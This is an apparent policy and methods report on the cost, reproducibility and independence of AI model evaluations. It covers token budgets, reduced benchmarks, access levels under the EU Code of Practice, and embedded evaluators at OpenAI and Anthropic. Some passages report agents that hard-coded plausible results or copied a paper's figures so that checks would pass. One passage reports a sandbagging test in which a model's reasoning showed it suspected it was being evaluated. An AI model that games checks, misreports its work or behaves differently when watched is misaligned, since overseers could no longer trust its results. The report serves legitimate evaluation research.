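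A tighter token limit usually lowers scores. In the British institute's hacking tests, which OpenAI summarises, performance was up to 59% better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and it was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator who could afford only 10 million would have understated the model's hacking ability, however many times they repeated the test.

Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which hacking agents' performance grew with the logarithm of the tokens they used. If that pattern holds, each further improvement of the same size costs ten times as much as the last. At September 2025 prices, 100 million tokens cost at least $125 with GPT-5 and at least $1,500 with Claude Opus 4.1, before any discount for repeated text.

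Larger budgets don't always improve scores. Higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons on HAL, though chance probably affected many of these because HAL generally ran each configuration once. Seah and colleagues saw almost no benefit above 2.5 million tokens with two weaker models. An evaluator can try a few items at two limits before paying for a full run at the higher one. OpenAI recommends reporting the score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the highest limit the evaluator can afford.

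Evaluators who put off backfilling until it gets cheaper may wait a long time. The falling prices that Gundlach and colleagues found come largely from newer, cheaper models that match the scores of older ones. Companies rarely change the price of a particular model, though o3 became 80% cheaper. Some old models became more expensive when the cheapest providers stopped offering them. An evaluator who backfills only the affordable models gets a trend for those models, which may differ from the trend at the frontier.

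### How to divide $1,630

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists the prices of HAL's runs. The median price of a run on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified is $163, or $3.26 per task. At that price, an evaluator with $1,630 could run the 50 tasks ten times or, if the remaining tasks cost the same, run the full 500-task test once.

The table assumes that the model solves 60% of tasks and has a within-item variance of 0.08, which makes the between-item variance 0.16. The standard error includes both variances, so it applies to claims about programming problems of this kind in general. The cost of reading time is based on a wage of $75 an hour.

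| Use of the $1,630 | Standard error (points) | Claim it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, once | 2.2 | How good the model is at such problems |
| 50 tasks, ten times | 5.8 | The model's average on these 50 tasks |
| 50 tasks, once, with up to ten times the tokens | 6.9 | What the model can do with a large budget |
| 50 tasks, five times, and five runs of a reference model | 5.9 | That the test still behaves as before |
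| 50 tasks, once, and about 20 hours of reading | 6.9 | That the successes and failures are genuine |

Adding items is much better than adding repeats for supporting a claim about general ability. When a second team copies the whole set-up, adding either works equally well, because the standard error of the difference between the teams' scores is 1.8 points in both cases.

Someone checking an existing HAL score doesn't have this choice, because the check has to use the same 50 tasks. Repeating the check also helps only to a limited extent. Going from one run to ten lowers the standard error of the gap between the two scores only from 5.7 points to 4.2, because most of the remaining error comes from HAL's single run.

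Running the reference model is the best value in the table. Spending half the money on it raises the standard error of the new model's score by only 0.1 points. If the evaluator has five stored runs of the reference model, comparing them with the five new ones would give about an 80% chance of detecting a fault that lowers its score by 7 points. The comparison would often miss a smaller fault.

The larger token limit would probably cost less than $1,630, because an attempt that succeeds early doesn't use all its tokens. The same sum would also backfill results for ten older models, with one run each. The evaluator wouldn't have these choices with an expensive model. HAL's most expensive run on the 50 tasks cost $1,600, so the evaluator could afford only one ordinary run.

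### Running only the informative items

Evaluators can save money by running fewer, well-chosen tasks. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents solve or fail do little to distinguish them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. The 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified shrank to 21 tasks, with a median saving of about $95 per run.

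The reduced tests largely preserved the rankings from the full tests. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, agreement averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. Random subsets of the same size were riskier, with agreement as low as 0.54.

The reduced tests predicted full scores less reliably than they predicted rankings. With the best selection method for each benchmark, they explained 90% of the variation in full scores in the easiest check, but 65% when the agents used a harness missing from the earlier data. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting rankings from a reduced test and avoiding claims about absolute ability.

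The method also requires somebody to first run five to ten agents on the full test to find which tasks are of medium difficulty. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, only 4 of 65 tasks qualified, which is too few to use. A sudden improvement in models can make the chosen tasks too easy, so the evaluator has to return to the full test from time to time.

Selecting tasks of medium difficulty may even make fidelity harder to check, because a given model's results on them probably vary more from one attempt to the next. If the within-item variance doubled to 0.16 on the 21 remaining tasks, the standard error of the gap between two single runs would rise from 5.7 points to 12.3. The method also discards easy tasks, which help detect faults because a capable model that suddenly fails them is probably running in a broken environment. An evaluator who uses a reduced test for rankings should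 keep some easy tasks for this purpose.

### Sharing software, records and repairs

Kapoor and colleagues say that HAL's common harness cut the time to set up a benchmark from weeks to hours. It also runs attempts on hundreds of virtual machines at once, so evaluations that took weeks now take hours. While building it, they fixed bugs in two widely used open-source libraries, which also helps other evaluators.

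Shared records can save even more, because they let others answer new questions without running any models. Ndzomga's study of item selection used results that others had already paid for, including HAL runs that cost about $46,000. Most benchmarks publish only total scores, so Ndzomga asks their operators to release one simple file with a row for every agent and task. For Ledger, the file would have 40 rows per model.

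When evaluators share software, a mistake in it can affect all their results. The official repository for tau-bench included a harness with worked examples for the agent, and some of those examples came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues found the leak only after paying for a full set of runs, and had to discard the results. Two evaluators who used that harness could have got closely matching results that were both wrong.

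A harness that works with every test can also understate what models can do. HAL's general-purpose harness scored lower than the specialised one in 11 of 12 comparisons on the small SWE-bench test and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in most cases, so an evaluator has to decide whether the saving is worth the lower score.

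Sharing the work of maintaining benchmarks is harder than sharing software. After finding the flaws in tau-bench, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that another team had already reported many of them. They propose a public register of each benchmark's known problems, which would prevent some of this duplicated work. The register wouldn't settle disagreements about which items to leave out, such as those over SWE-bench Verified, unless someone had the authority to decide. Entries for tests with secret items would also need restricted access, since a detailed description of a fault can give away the answer.

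### AI agents that move and repair tests

AI agents might do some of this work more cheaply than people. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce a published paper's results using its code. The median cost on HAL was $1.47 per task, compared with $3,000 for a week of an engineer's time at $75 an hour. But moving a test to a new framework takes more work than running existing code. PaperBench, from OpenAI, is closer to re-implementation because agents must rebuild a paper's experiments without the original code.

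The most worrying failure is a reproduction that only looks successful. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the checks. Kirgis and colleagues list cases where agents reported a paper's figures from a text file without running the scripts. An agent moving Ledger to a new framework might similarly report the accounting group's original score of 65% even though the new test didn't work.

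Graders can also reject good work. An overly strict rule for comparing numbers made CORE-Bench understate Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. In about 40% of failed tasks on CORE-Bench and two other benchmarks, the agent hit at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a missing file. A low score may therefore be a poor measure of how useful an agent would be for maintenance.

An evaluator can reduce the risk of a faked success by hiding the expected score from the agent, so that it can't pass by copying the number. For Ledger, the agent would get the code and the items but not the 65% or the stored outputs. A person would then do a conformance run. The whole process takes much less time than moving the test by hand.

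There is stronger evidence for using agents to look for faults and leaving the decision to people. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath began with an AI-assisted review, and the review of tau-bench worked similarly. Most of HAL's evidence on agents comes from models released by mid-2025. Newer agents can probably do more of the work, but they may also be better at producing convincing fakes.

### Funding and staff that last

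For a small test, upkeep costs more in staff time than in model calls. Suppose someone does a conformance run on Ledger every three months, with three runs of a reference model each time. At HAL's average price per attempt, the year's 480 attempts would cost about $880. That is less than the cost of two days of an engineer's time at $75 an hour, and fixing one broken library would cost more.

Outside funding often covers model runs more easily than staff. Philanthropic and university funders supported HAL, and OpenAI donated credits for its models. OpenRouter paid for Epoch AI's experiments on its platform. Evaluators can use credits for repeat runs and backfilling, but not to pay an engineer or a transcript reader. Apart from any conflict of interest, donated credits may also lead evaluators to test the donor's models more thoroughly than others.

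Keeping an evaluation faithful requires support for longer than a typical project lasts. In October 2025, Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain and improve HAL over the following two years. Gundlach and colleagues argue that high costs have made much benchmarking unaffordable for academics and led to the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis. These firms can afford to test many models, but they keep some information private, including costs and past prices, so outsiders have less information to work from if a firm closes or changes its methods.

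Staff turnover can waste earlier spending. If the engineer who adapted a benchmark leaves without good notes, the next one may have to repeat a week's work and will probably make some choices differently. Stable funding and leadership helped the Norwegian parenting programme avoid this. AI evaluation is a small field, and new projects compete for the same people. METR's work inside Anthropic may produce better evidence about Anthropic's models, but it leaves staff less time for public measurements unless METR hires more people.

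A funder who wants a series to last could pay for the old and new maintainers to work together for a period, so that the new maintainer can do a full conformance run while the old one is there to explain any differences. This would be hard to arrange under a grant that ends when the benchmark is published.

### What to put first

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators with few resources will have to set priorities, but calls it "an open question" what those should be. It also leaves open whether running a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice. Researchers have suggested several answers.

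Kirgis and colleagues would prioritize reading transcripts. They consider the objection that a fixed budget might be better spent on more runs or tasks, because AI reviewers make mistakes and are expensive on very long transcripts. They reply that a reviewer reads each transcript only a few times, while the agent processes its record again at every step, and that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than extra runs. They don't give a cost comparison to support this. The tau-bench result is good evidence for their view when a test is flawed, but reading would be less useful on a test that others had already checked.

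Bjarnason and colleagues' work on random variation supports spending on repeat runs, since a single run can't establish a small improvement. Ndzomga would run fewer tasks so that evaluators have the resources to compare more agents. OpenAI prioritizes the harness and budget for claims about what a model can do, because a model that runs out of tokens hasn't shown its ability.

These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they protect different claims. All of them can start with a small trial, which the International Network recommends before any full run. Running five of the 50 SWE-bench tasks at the median price costs about $16, and a person can read all five transcripts in an afternoon. A similar trial might have revealed the leak in the tau-bench harness before HAL paid for the full evaluation.

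When there are too many transcripts to read, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some chosen at random and some that show warning signs, such as reaching a limit, succeeding in suspiciously few steps, or failing an easy task when the model solved harder ones. Evaluators should spend a few hours on this before running extra repeats, because repeats can't correct a faulty test.

After the trial, it makes sense to spend the remaining money on whatever could most easily reverse the conclusion. If the claim is that a model can't break into a network, that means a higher token limit and a better harness. If two models have similar scores, it means more items and repeats. If the score belongs to a series that has run for years, it means running the reference model.

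Sometimes the evaluator can't afford even that and has to make a narrower claim, such as "The model did not break into the network within 10 million tokens." This is less useful to a regulator than a statement about what the model can do, but it is accurate, and a better-funded evaluator can later repeat the test with a higher limit.

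## Rules, access and continued help from model developers

Even a well-funded evaluator who wants to repeat a test needs the model, the original settings and permission to publish. The company that made the model usually controls all three. Laws, standards and contracts have started to limit that control, but most still leave the company a large say in who tests its models and what the testers see.

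### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. (The Act calls the model developer a "provider", whoever owns the servers.)

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the test measures and not a fault in the set-up. External validity means the result also holds in real use, and reproducibility means repeating the evaluation gives consistent results.

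An evaluation can be reproducible even if nobody outside the company has repeated it. If a company runs the same harness on its own servers ten times and gets similar scores, it has shown that the score is stable. But a stable score can still be misleading. Ledger's 50%, from the model that ran out of tokens, was misleading and would probably have been stable too.

The Code also requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues interpret Appendix 3.4 to mean that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Companies must also provide the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results "where appropriate" for the risk and the method. Test sets and past results are very useful for a replication, but the condition lets a company argue that it need not share them.

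Evaluators have often had less than 20 days of access. The non-profit evaluator Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own harness or re-run failed tests. But during a longer access period, the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

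The European Commission, the EU's executive, can evaluate models itself. The Act mentions access through the normal interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In a comment on the Commission's draft rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning non-profit, notes that under the draft this includes model weights, the systems that host the model and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The institute welcomes the list partly because it would reduce the risk of long legal disputes over access. If the final rules keep the list, a public body could repeat a company's evaluation without depending on the company's goodwill.

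### Three levels of access

Because the Code doesn't define "appropriate", Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026 for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Token probabilities, choice of sampling method, further training on the evaluator's data | Full view of its internal activity |
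| How it runs | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings | Detailed design of the harness |
| The company's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 is the minimum under the Code, that AL2 matches the best current practice and that AL3 goes beyond it. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they could judge current practice only from public information.

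The levels suit a search for hidden dangers better than a replication. Someone checking a company's score on an ordinary benchmark may need no model access beyond the public version, but does need the temperature, the harness and the details of the original run. They would get the temperature only at AL2, and the harness design and transcripts only at AL3, which also includes access that carries far greater security risks. But a company doesn't have to offer the same level in every row, so it could give a replicator the harness and transcripts, which most published results lack, while keeping the model's internals private.

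Deeper access to the model can also save money. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, an evaluator who can see the probability of each token can read off the model's chance of choosing the right answer without repeated runs. This is less simple when the model reasons at length first.

None of the three levels includes access to a model after the company has replaced it, though Charnock and colleagues say such access is important for independent replication. This is a serious omission for a test that has to last for years, because reference models and backfilling both depend on old models.

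In the same month, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes independent audits, launched a separate scale with a confusingly similar name, "AI Assurance Levels". It grades how much confidence an audit can give, so its Level 1 doesn't mean the same thing as AL1. The Decoder reports that Level 1 roughly matches today's limited outside testing, while Level 4 would be reliable enough to support international treaties.

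### Standards that nobody has to follow

NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, is the American counterpart to the Code's technical requirements, though it isn't a law. The International Network based its own guide on the NIST draft and took three design principles from it: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost. NIST uses the term "performance optimisation" for what other writers call elicitation.

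The Network also says that evaluators who adjust a prompt or grading rubric during a test should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A second team could then see whether a prompt was changed because the model had misunderstood the task or was simply the best of 30 versions somebody had tried.

The Network's guide doesn't fully cover tests of agents, and it leaves out tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to misbehave. Evaluators depend most on the model developer in these areas. The Network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to the NIST draft and other work for the rest.

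AEF-1, a standard with a checklist, covers the relationship between the evaluator and the company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it in December 2025. Transluce, itself an evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. It also recommends that evaluators receive system prompts, information about training, the company's internal results and known weaknesses, where these are relevant. The company must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest.

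OpenAI wants future standards to cover the content of reports. It says a report should give the claim that the test supports, the kind of tasks, the model and its settings, the harness, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for cheating, leaked answers and broken tasks, with exceptions for security and confidentiality. The list is for outside evaluators, but companies could also apply it to the scores they announce themselves. With this information, Epoch AI would have had to guess much less about o3's 25% score on FrontierMath.

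### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Leading companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. A company that clearly committed to letting outsiders repeat its tests would therefore risk a fine if it broke that commitment, though a vague commitment would be hard to enforce.

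Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they give a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Companies received partial scores for partial commitments. For example, Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk because it described a similar role in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it.

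Companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. In the part on analysing and evaluating risk, the median was 17%, and such a company would have scored only 39%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, which makes it difficult for an outsider to show that a company broke a commitment.

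The scoring required judgement and covered only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. It was also based on documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has written. OpenAI, for instance, says that METR and Apollo have had access to its models' reasoning for their evaluations since GPT-5. This access is useful whatever OpenAI's framework promises, but a company can withdraw access that it hasn't committed to providing.

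### OpenAI's argument for its own guidance

Companies may also offer more help than an evaluator wants. In May 2026, OpenAI argued that outsiders need some of its knowledge to test its models properly, but some steps in its argument are much stronger than others.

It begins with the claim that a score depends on the harness and the budget as well as the model. Plenty of evidence supports this, including experiments by evaluators with no stake in OpenAI's products.

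OpenAI argues that a claim about what a model can do should reflect its strongest credible performance. It calls a result "a measurement failure" if an avoidable limit in the harness held the model back. This standard is more convincing for claims about danger than for claims meant to inform a buyer who will use ordinary software and settings.

The next assumption is that the model developer has knowledge that evaluators can't easily get for themselves. OpenAI's main example, that GPT-5.5 does better on cyber tests with compaction, is weak support, because a skilled outsider could have tried compaction without being told. Apollo's test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging) is better evidence. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its release or cause the company to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost everything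 correctly. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have got the same reassuring scores without learning why they deserved caution.

OpenAI concludes that evaluators should have its guidance and should run at least a Codex baseline as a "common floor". The baseline is easy to defend because Codex is open source, so a second team can inspect it and run the same version, and evaluators can still use a better harness as well. The guidance is harder to defend, since other teams can't repeat a score that depends on advice only selected evaluators have received. OpenAI says that it shares the guidance with evaluators, but not that it has published it.

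Help from the company may also lead evaluators to stop once they get a reasonable score by following its guidance, even though an attacker would keep trying. OpenAI's argument covers only tests of models' capabilities and safeguards, and the company says in its post that it doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave.

### The argument against depending on the company

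Critics worry about what happens to an evaluator who reports a bad result. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's members share staff and funders with each other and with the AI industry. It compares embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The comparison is unfavorable to the evaluators because those inspectors work for a public regulator and don't need an invitation from the plant.

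When people involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, Bak-Coleman examined it in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He invents a case to show what AEF-1 would miss. A man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a kind report because he fears a harsh one would cost him both the job and the next invitation. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

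Bak-Coleman's real examples are milder. The checklist covers staff who work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not those who recently left, consulted for it or are discussing a job. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman's link leads to the assessment's section on disclosures. That reflects well on METR, but a less careful evaluator could have answered "No" without mentioning the talks.

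Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids the company under test from controlling the assessor but doesn't forbid its competitors from doing so. Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models, is one of OpenAI's outside assessors, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. He notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

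The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published two months before his first post, is stricter than AEF-1 on two of these points. It says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator or do other significant business with it, which would cover competitors. It also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. This partly addresses the fear of losing the next contract, but no funding rule can make a company invite the same evaluator back. On job offers and recent employment, the letter only asks evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts. It also does not say how large an investment counts as ownership.

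Financial dependence on developers is the hardest kind for evaluators to end. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a shared fund, with the first contributions coming through the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then depend less on the company it was testing. But the Frontier Model Forum represents the developers, so the fund would also need managers who could support work that embarrassed all of those developers.

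These objections don't refute OpenAI's argument, because an evaluator with a conflict of interest can still be right that the harness needs compaction. The two arguments conflict only when the evaluator can't get the knowledge without becoming dependent on the company. Private interviews, renewable access and possible jobs can create a lot of dependence, while reading a public document creates almost none.

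How far to trust a company's advice also depends on which result the company would prefer. Advice that makes a model look more dangerous is less suspect than advice that raises a score the company wants to advertise or makes a safeguard look stronger.

### Using the developer's help without relying on it

The simplest compromise is for the company to publish its guidance, with a date and the model version it applies to. Evaluators could cite the version of the guidance they used, and later teams could follow the same instructions. Critics could check whether the advice suits the model in general or only one benchmark. Publishing all the guidance for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge might help attackers. For those tests, the company could publish the ordinary settings and give the rest to any evaluator who meets stated security conditions. This rule would prevent the company from choosing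 only friendly evaluators.

Paired runs would show how much the developer's help matters. The evaluator runs the test with its own best set-up, then with the company's settings, keeping the items, budget and scoring the same. Suppose a new model solves 50% of Ledger's items in the evaluator's harness and 65% in the company's. With five runs in each harness and a within-item variance of 0.08, the standard error of the gap is 2.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Publishing both scores lets readers decide which one applies to them. ARC Prize did much the same when it published GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses.

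The order of the runs matters because an evaluator that has seen the company's prompt can't easily design its own set-up independently. Paired runs also double the cost, though a small evaluator could run the second set-up on a sample of items and run the rest only if the scores differ.

A company can also comment after the evaluator has recorded the model's outputs and original score. It might point out, for example, that the reasoning effort setting never reached the model. The evaluator can then correct the mistake and publish both scores with the company's explanation. Without the original score, readers can't tell whether the evaluator fixed a real mistake or negotiated the result with the company. The evaluator should also check high scores for faults, since the company is unlikely to.

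### Secret items and open replication

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest and excellent access may still be unable to let anyone else check its work, because the test is secret. To reduce the risk of leaked answers, OpenAI recommends private or new tasks where possible, and the International Network advises keeping questions or answers private. Some items would be dangerous to publish even if they never leaked into training data. In its summary of the Network's discussions, AISI, the British AI Security Institute, describes a tension between openness about methods and "limiting the replication of concerning capabilities". AISI considers what evaluators should share an open question, though a less pressing one for ordinary public benchmarks.

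Keeping test items secret makes a rising score more convincing, because a rise on a public test like GPQA Diamond may come from leaked answers. But secrecy also makes the score harder to verify, since readers have to trust whoever holds the items, whereas anyone can find a discrepancy in a public test.

An evaluator can share secret test items with a second team under a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for sensitive material, including supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which files. They discuss these mainly as ways to protect a company's secrets from evaluators. Most would protect a test equally well, although each new team would still be another possible source of leaks.

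Alternatively, the test author can keep the items and run the second team's harness on them. This would catch errors in the first team's harness, settings or provider, but not errors in the stored answers, since the second team never sees those. This check would probably have missed FrontierMath's errors. Writing new items to the same specification avoids the need to share anything, but the scores can then differ only because the new items are easier or harder.

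Testing a commercial model creates a further problem, because the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret from the company but normally has to send them to the company's servers. The company also wants to keep its model hidden from the evaluator. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, might eventually allow the test to run without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues caution that current versions need everyone online at the same time and that such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

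### Embedded evaluators in 2026

Companies have recently promised to solve the access problem by letting evaluators work inside them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. NPR reports that the accord's voluntary steps include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted in October that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

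The Forum's letter gives a standard for judging these promises. It calls for outside evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, to speak privately with staff, and to publish subject only to limited, temporary redactions. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, as reported, comes close to this standard on access.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. ITPro describes what each of the four assessors will do, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the limits on the first three.

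| Assessor | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
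| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi, a more sympathetic critic, calls the partners credible and the work valuable, but also says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

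Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, which would make a contractual right to interview employees less useful.

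Most of these arrangements are not replications. Of the four assessors, only Transluce is assigned to examine OpenAI's existing tests, and outsiders could not repeat an investigation that relies on unreleased models, source code and conversations with engineers. In its letter, the Forum says that embedded evaluators should supplement, not replace, wider access for independent researchers.

Apollo's terms show how an outside evaluator can learn something from a developer but be unable to pass it on. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer explained that a token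 limit existed only to save money, Apollo would understand the test better, but the next evaluator might never learn the reason.
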